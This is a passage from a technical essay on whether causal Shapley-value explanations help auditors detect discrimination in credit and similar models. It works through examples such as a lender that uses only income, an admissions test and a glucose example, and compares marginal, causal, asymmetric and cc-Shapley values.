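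The rescaling can even reverse an explanation. For the warm winter day in the bike rental example, the causal values were −800 for season and 1,300 for temperature, which add up to 500. Suppose season accounts for 65% of the total effects. The weighted values are then −520 and 455, which add up to −65. To get back to 500, we have to multiply both by about −7.7. Season then gets 4,000 and temperature −3,500, as if winter had increased rentals and the warmth had reduced them.

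A more basic problem for an auditor is that the weights depend on what affects the real outcome, not on what the model uses. Ng and colleagues prove that a feature with no path to the outcome in the learned graph gets an attribution of zero, however the model uses it. If race has no effect on default, a lender's model could refuse people because of their race, and race would still get an attribution of zero.

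The first Causal SHAP experiment used artificial data in which smoking and stress caused both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a value of zero and came closest to the reference values for the other two features. But those reference values came from applying SHAP to only smoking and stress. The model with all three features evidently did use coffee, because marginal SHAP, which treats features as independent, gave coffee 1.82, and it gives zero to any feature a model ignores. Causal SHAP's zero therefore correctly reflects coffee's lack of effect on lung cancer risk, but misrepresents the model's use of coffee.

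Causal SHAP's margin was also smaller than it appears. The published "root mean squared errors" are 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 1.6357 for the next-best method, but these figures match sums of squared errors. When converted to root mean squared errors, Causal SHAP's error is about a tenth of the next-best method's, not a hundredth.

Ng and colleagues also tested Causal SHAP on two medical data sets, one on irritable bowel syndrome and one on colorectal cancer. They added features in order of attributed importance and measured how well the predictions separated patients from others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and 0.6271, while the best alternatives scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. With standard deviations of about 0.02 across five runs, these differences are too small to show that Causal SHAP is better. The test also doesn't show whether the learned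 graphs were right, and it left out ordinary causal Shapley values.

The PC algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It also has trouble with near-copies, which worry auditors most. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, income gives no further information about X1 once we know X2, or about X2 once we know X1. The algorithm can therefore remove the links from income to both, even if group membership strongly affects income.

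Bucur also mentions researchers who learned a complete graph with the DirectLiNGAM algorithm. If effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, this algorithm can find the direction of an arrow between just two features. But it too assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and it can't find the direction between exact copies of a feature because they have no noise to learn from.

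Poor records can also leave variables out of a causal graph. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* describes a graph learned from patients' social circumstances. Drug abuse could plausibly affect both employment and hospital admissions, but the records listed it as "unknown" for every patient, so it is missing from the graph.

### Who should draw the graph?

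Lee and colleagues call the graph "a modeling input rather than an observed ground truth". In an audit, the choice of graph can decide the result. The developer may know the data best, but also has a reason to prefer a graph that clears the model. So it would make sense for the auditor to agree on the graph with independent experts before anyone computes an attribution.

Data can reveal an error in a causal graph only if the graph rules something out. A missing arrow implies that two features are independent once certain others are known, and data can be used to test this. But users of *shapr* supply only an order of groups, so every feature may depend on all earlier ones. Such a graph fits any data set, so no observation of applicants could prove the developer's order wrong.

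An auditor can report attributions under several plausible graphs instead of relying on one. Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal connections between socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the USA*, for a model that predicted case rates by county. They called the choice of causal order "quite subjective" and tried six orders. One put the non-white share of the population first, and another put employment and income before it.

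For the East Coast in early 2020, the non-white share, population density and commuting time were the three most important features under all three orders in the main text. On the West Coast, the share of people in employment was among the top three under two of the three orders. Banerjee and colleagues also randomly rearranged the groups in their first order 20 times. The three most important features changed little, but less important ones varied widely.

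This is reassuring about the overall ranking, but less so about any single explanation. The rearrangements also kept the same features together in each group, so they did not test the grouping. Reordering also cannot correct for a common cause that is missing from the data.

In the running example, the attribution to group membership ranges across the four graphs from 1/4 to 1/2 for model A and from 0 to 1/4 for model B. It is positive for model A whichever graph is right. For model B, it is positive only if group membership affects X2, so the auditor knows to find out how people came to attend one school or the other. Asymmetric causal values would range from 0 to 1/2 for both models, so the ranges alone would not distinguish them.

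## Do causal Shapley values answer the question an auditor asks?

Even with a correct graph, a causal Shapley value is useful to an auditor only if it answers her question. "Does the model use race?" can mean at least three things:

- The formula question: does the output change if someone alters the recorded attribute and leaves all other inputs alone?
- The influence question: does the attribute affect decisions at all, for example by affecting income?
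- The outcome question: does the attribute matter for what the model is meant to predict, such as whether people really default?

The answers can differ. If a lender's model uses only income, and group membership lowers income, the answer to the formula question is no but the answer to the influence question is yes. The outcome question depends on who defaults, so nobody can answer it by examining the model alone.

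### Changing an input or changing a person

Janzing and colleagues address the formula question. They argue for marginal values because intervening on the program's inputs doesn't change a person's true features. For example, a clerk can type in a false income without changing what the person earns.

This argument requires no causal graph of the world, which is a considerable advantage given how much a wrong graph can distort an explanation.

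The experiments that Janzing and colleagues add are less convincing. They used linear models and took the correct attribution for a feature to be its weight times its distance from the average, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. Marginal values therefore inevitably came closer to this standard than conditional ones, both in simulations and in 1,000 linear models of smartphone motion data.

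Heskes and colleagues do not dispute that the argument correctly describes the algorithm. They object that marginal values ignore root causes, which bears on the influence question but does not change the answer to the formula question.

### A lender that uses only income

An invented example shows what each side gets right. A lender's score equals the applicant's income in thousands. Half of the applicants belong to group 1, and membership lowers income from an average of 45 to an average of 35. The overall average is 40. With the correct graph, group → income, the attributions are:

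| Applicant | Marginal: group | Marginal: income | Causal: group | Causal: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, income 35 | 0 | −5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Group 0, income 35 | 0 | −5 | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| Group 1, income 60 | 0 | +20 | −2.5 | +22.5 |

The marginal values answer the formula question correctly. The first two applicants have the same score for the same reason, and changing their recorded group would not change that score. An auditor who took the causal value of −2.5 as evidence that the formula contains group membership would wrongly accuse the lender.

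The marginal values of zero are misleading for the influence question. Membership in group 1 lowers scores by ten points on average, and the causal values show that this effect exists.

Causal Shapley values are less good at showing the size of group membership's effect. The average score in group 1 is 5 points below the overall average, but group membership gets only −2.5, because in half of the orderings income is already known and group membership adds nothing. Suppose the lender also lists education and occupation as inputs, although its formula ignores them, and that group membership affects education, education affects occupation, and occupation affects income. Group membership then contributes only when it comes first of the four features, so its attribution shrinks to −1.25, even though the scores and the population are the same. Asymmetric causal values would give −5 in both cases.

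The causal values also describe groups more than individuals. The applicant who earns 60 gets the same −2.5 for group membership as the one who earns 35. The intervention estimates the average effect of group membership on income, so it can't show whether a particular applicant would have earned more in the other group.

### Do the direct and indirect parts separate the questions?

A nonzero direct part of a causal Shapley value, if calculated exactly, proves that the formula uses the attribute, though a zero doesn't prove the opposite. If the formula does not contain the attribute, replacing a random value of the attribute with the actual one never changes the output, so the direct part is exactly zero under any graph. In the income example, the whole −2.5 is indirect.

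But the size of the direct part depends on inputs that never occur. Take the running example with the arrow X1 → X2 and a refused person with X1 = X2 = 1. As before, a is the model's output on the impossible row (1, 0) and b is its output on (0, 1). The two parts for group membership are

$$\text{direct}=\tfrac14+\tfrac{a-b}{4},\qquad \text{indirect}=\tfrac{1-a}{4}$$

The direct part is the marginal Shapley value again, with the same weakness. All the models in the next table refuse the same people:

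| Model | a | b | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: X1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B: X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 if either feature is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2X2 − X1 | −1 | 2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

A developer can bring the direct part close to zero even if the model's outputs must be probabilities. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.98, the direct part is 0.01, which an auditor could easily mistake for estimation error.

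With causes first (here, X1), the total for group membership is 1/2 for every model in the table, so the developer cannot manipulate that total. But the developer can still choose how much of it appears to come from the formula, because the direct part is a/2 and the indirect part is (1 − a)/2.

A better attribution method would not remove this difficulty, because the formula question is partly about what the model would do with inputs that nobody has. An auditor who can read the code can check directly whether the attribute is in the formula, but one who sees only decisions about real people can't distinguish model A from model B.

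### Allowing for legitimate reasons

An auditor may also accept some indirect effects, such as the effect of gender on university admission through choice of department. Frye, Rowat and Feige designed a test for such cases, based on asymmetric Shapley values. It checks for unresolved discrimination, in which a sensitive attribute influences the output by a route other than through resolving variables, the features that the auditor accepts as legitimate reasons.

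The test uses only orderings in which every resolving variable comes before every sensitive attribute. The attribution for gender then measures what gender adds once the department is known. If gender adds nothing, the auditor concludes that it affects admission only through the department.

This is the purpose of the two artificial admissions data sets described earlier. In both, 80% of women and 20% of men apply to the more competitive department, and test scores have the same distribution for men and women. In the second set, two-thirds of men and one-third of women also have a referral that the data do not record. We calculate from the published admission formula that the referrals give men an advantage of about 11 percentage points within each department. (The formula swaps the departments, but the admission rates match the description in the text.)

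The networks trained on the two sets classified 73.6% and 73.2% of test cases correctly, and the overall admission rates were similar too, so neither comparison would have revealed the difference. The test revealed it because gender's average attribution vanished only for the first network. The second network had no data on referrals, so it could reproduce men's advantage only by using gender itself.

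In a case this simple, an auditor could have compared men's and women's admission rates within each department. The Shapley version is more useful when there are many resolving variables and few people share the same values of all of them.

The test can also give a false alarm. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and half of each gender have high test scores. All the women and the high-scoring men apply to the competitive department, and the low-scoring men apply elsewhere. The competitive department admits exactly those with high scores, so all of its male applicants get in but only half of its female applicants do.

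Gender then helps to predict admission once the department is known, because it gives information about the score. Three orderings put department before gender, and in one of them gender also comes before the score. For applicants to the competitive department, the average attribution to gender over these three orderings is 1/9 for a man and −1/18 for a woman, although the department judges everyone by score alone. The auditor can avoid this problem by making the score a resolving variable as well, but she has to know to do this. The data sets of Frye, Rowat and Feige avoid it because scores do not affect the choice of department.

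Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) criticize asymmetric values more generally in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*. They relate the attributions to how much of the output's variance each feature explains, and describe several cases in which dropping symmetry gives counter-intuitive results, which they consider arguably incorrect for finding a root cause.

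### What matters for the real outcome

The false alarm in the admissions example is a case of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and knowing its value can make unrelated causes informative about each other. Department choice is a collider because it depends on both gender and score.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a method that avoids this bias when measuring how much a feature matters for the real outcome Y. They observe the feature of interest but set the other features in the coalition by intervention:

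$$\phi^{cc}_j=\sum_{S\,:\,j\notin S}w_s\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(X_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S)]\bigr)$$

The "cc" stands for "causal context". Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and U is random noise. In the population, 15% have diabetes, C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and U has a standard deviation of 10.

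Suppose the glucose reading is 130. The probability of diabetes is over 99% after a light breakfast (C = 20) but about 0.04% after a heavy one (C = 100), because the heavy breakfast explains the high reading. Shapley values that use conditional averages of the real outcome therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes.

The cc-Shapley value for breakfast is zero. If someone sets the glucose level from outside, the level no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing it can't make breakfast informative about diabetes. Glucose still gets credit, and its attribution takes breakfast into account. More generally, Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a value of zero if the causal graph implies that it is independent of the outcome.

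They also computed causal Shapley values for a model trained on these data. Breakfast again got a negative attribution, which they call false. That criticism is fair if the question is what matters for diabetes, but the model does lower its prediction after a large breakfast, and must do so to be accurate. With an ideal model, the causal value for C = 100 and a glucose reading of 130 is about −0.19, which correctly answers the formula question. All of it comes from the coalition in which glucose is already known.

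In a second artificial example, a higher body-mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but its attribution was negative under the conventional method and positive under cc-Shapley. Martin and Haufe also predicted the level of one protein from seven others, using published cell data and a known causal graph. The protein PKC had mixed or negative conventional attributions, but its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive, as they were when PKC was considered alone. There was no independent measure of PKC's true importance, so this result is only suggestive.

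The method has several costs:

- The attributions generally do not add up to the gap between a prediction and the average.
- The calculation requires two fitted models for each feature and coalition.
- The graph has to include the outcome as well as the features, and no common cause may be missing.

A cc-Shapley value for the real outcome does not involve the lender's model, which is its main limitation for an auditor. It could help her assess a lender's claim that group membership is relevant to default, but it can't show how the lender uses group membership. A nonzero value also doesn't mean that the feature causes the outcome; glucose, for example, gets credit because diabetes raises it. The do-Shapley values described earlier, which credit only causes of the outcome, are zero for both glucose and breakfast.

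### When changing an input reveals a cause

A simpler check is to switch the recorded attribute for each applicant and see how the output changes. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the average change the average model intervention effect. For an attribute X_i that is 0 or 1, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X_i=1,X_{\text{rest}})-f(X_i=0,X_{\text{rest}})\right]$$

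where the other inputs keep their actual values. If this is nonzero, the formula uses the attribute. Cheng and colleagues work out when it also means that the attribute is a direct cause of the real outcome. They give four conditions:

- The data include all relevant variables.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.
- The data contain exactly the dependencies that the causal graph implies, an assumption called faithfulness.
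- The model gives the correct probability of the outcome for every combination of features.

Under these conditions, a feature that is not a direct cause adds no information once the direct causes are known, so changing it has no effect. For example, a model might predict more drownings when ice cream sales are high. If temperature causes both and the model includes it, changing the sales figure should make no difference.

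Positive and negative effects can cancel, so a zero effect does not rule out a direct cause, although Cheng and colleagues claim that it does. Suppose the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and the second feature is 1 for half the population. Switching the first feature from 0 to 1 raises the outcome for half the people and lowers it for the other half, so the average effect is zero even though the feature is a direct cause. This can happen even if all four conditions hold. An auditor should therefore also look at the changes for individual applicants.

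Unrecorded variables weaken the causal interpretation. If group membership affects default only through family wealth, and the data do not include wealth, switching the recorded group changes an accurate model's prediction. A feature that merely reflects an unrecorded cause also has a nonzero effect on the prediction. Cheng and colleagues accept such features as substitutes for the missing cause, but an auditor shouldn't conclude from a nonzero effect that group membership itself makes people default.

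They tested the theory on data from randomly generated causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables. When the data included all variables, the features with nonzero effects matched the direct causes almost perfectly. When they hid two to six variables that had recorded causes or effects, the match was between 84% and 99%. When the hidden variables were direct causes of the outcome and had no recorded causes or effects other than the outcome, the match was between 69% and 86%.

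False alarms, meaning features wrongly identified as causes, probably don't lower these figures. Cheng and colleagues define the match as the size of the union of the two sets divided by the number of true causes, a ratio that could never be below 100%. They presumably meant the intersection, which would make the figure the share of true causes that the method found.

An example with simulated car insurance claims shows that two equally accurate models can suggest different causes. A logistic regression and a random forest each predicted 98.6% of cases correctly. For the regression, the six largest effects all belonged to direct causes of the repair cost, such as severe damage to the car. For the forest, the severity of the accident ranked fourth and fifth, although in this simulation it affects the cost only through other variables.

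The theory does not cover the running example. The data violate faithfulness because, if X2 always equals X1, neither feature adds information once the other is known, even if one is a direct cause. The fourth condition also does not determine the model's output on (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the data contain no outcomes for those combinations.

Cheng and colleagues also consider models that learn how someone assigned labels, such as a lender's model trained on loan officers' past decisions. The outcome here is the officers' decision. They based it on the application, so no feature is an effect of it. If the data include everything the officers knew, and the other conditions hold, a nonzero effect for race means that the officers themselves used race.
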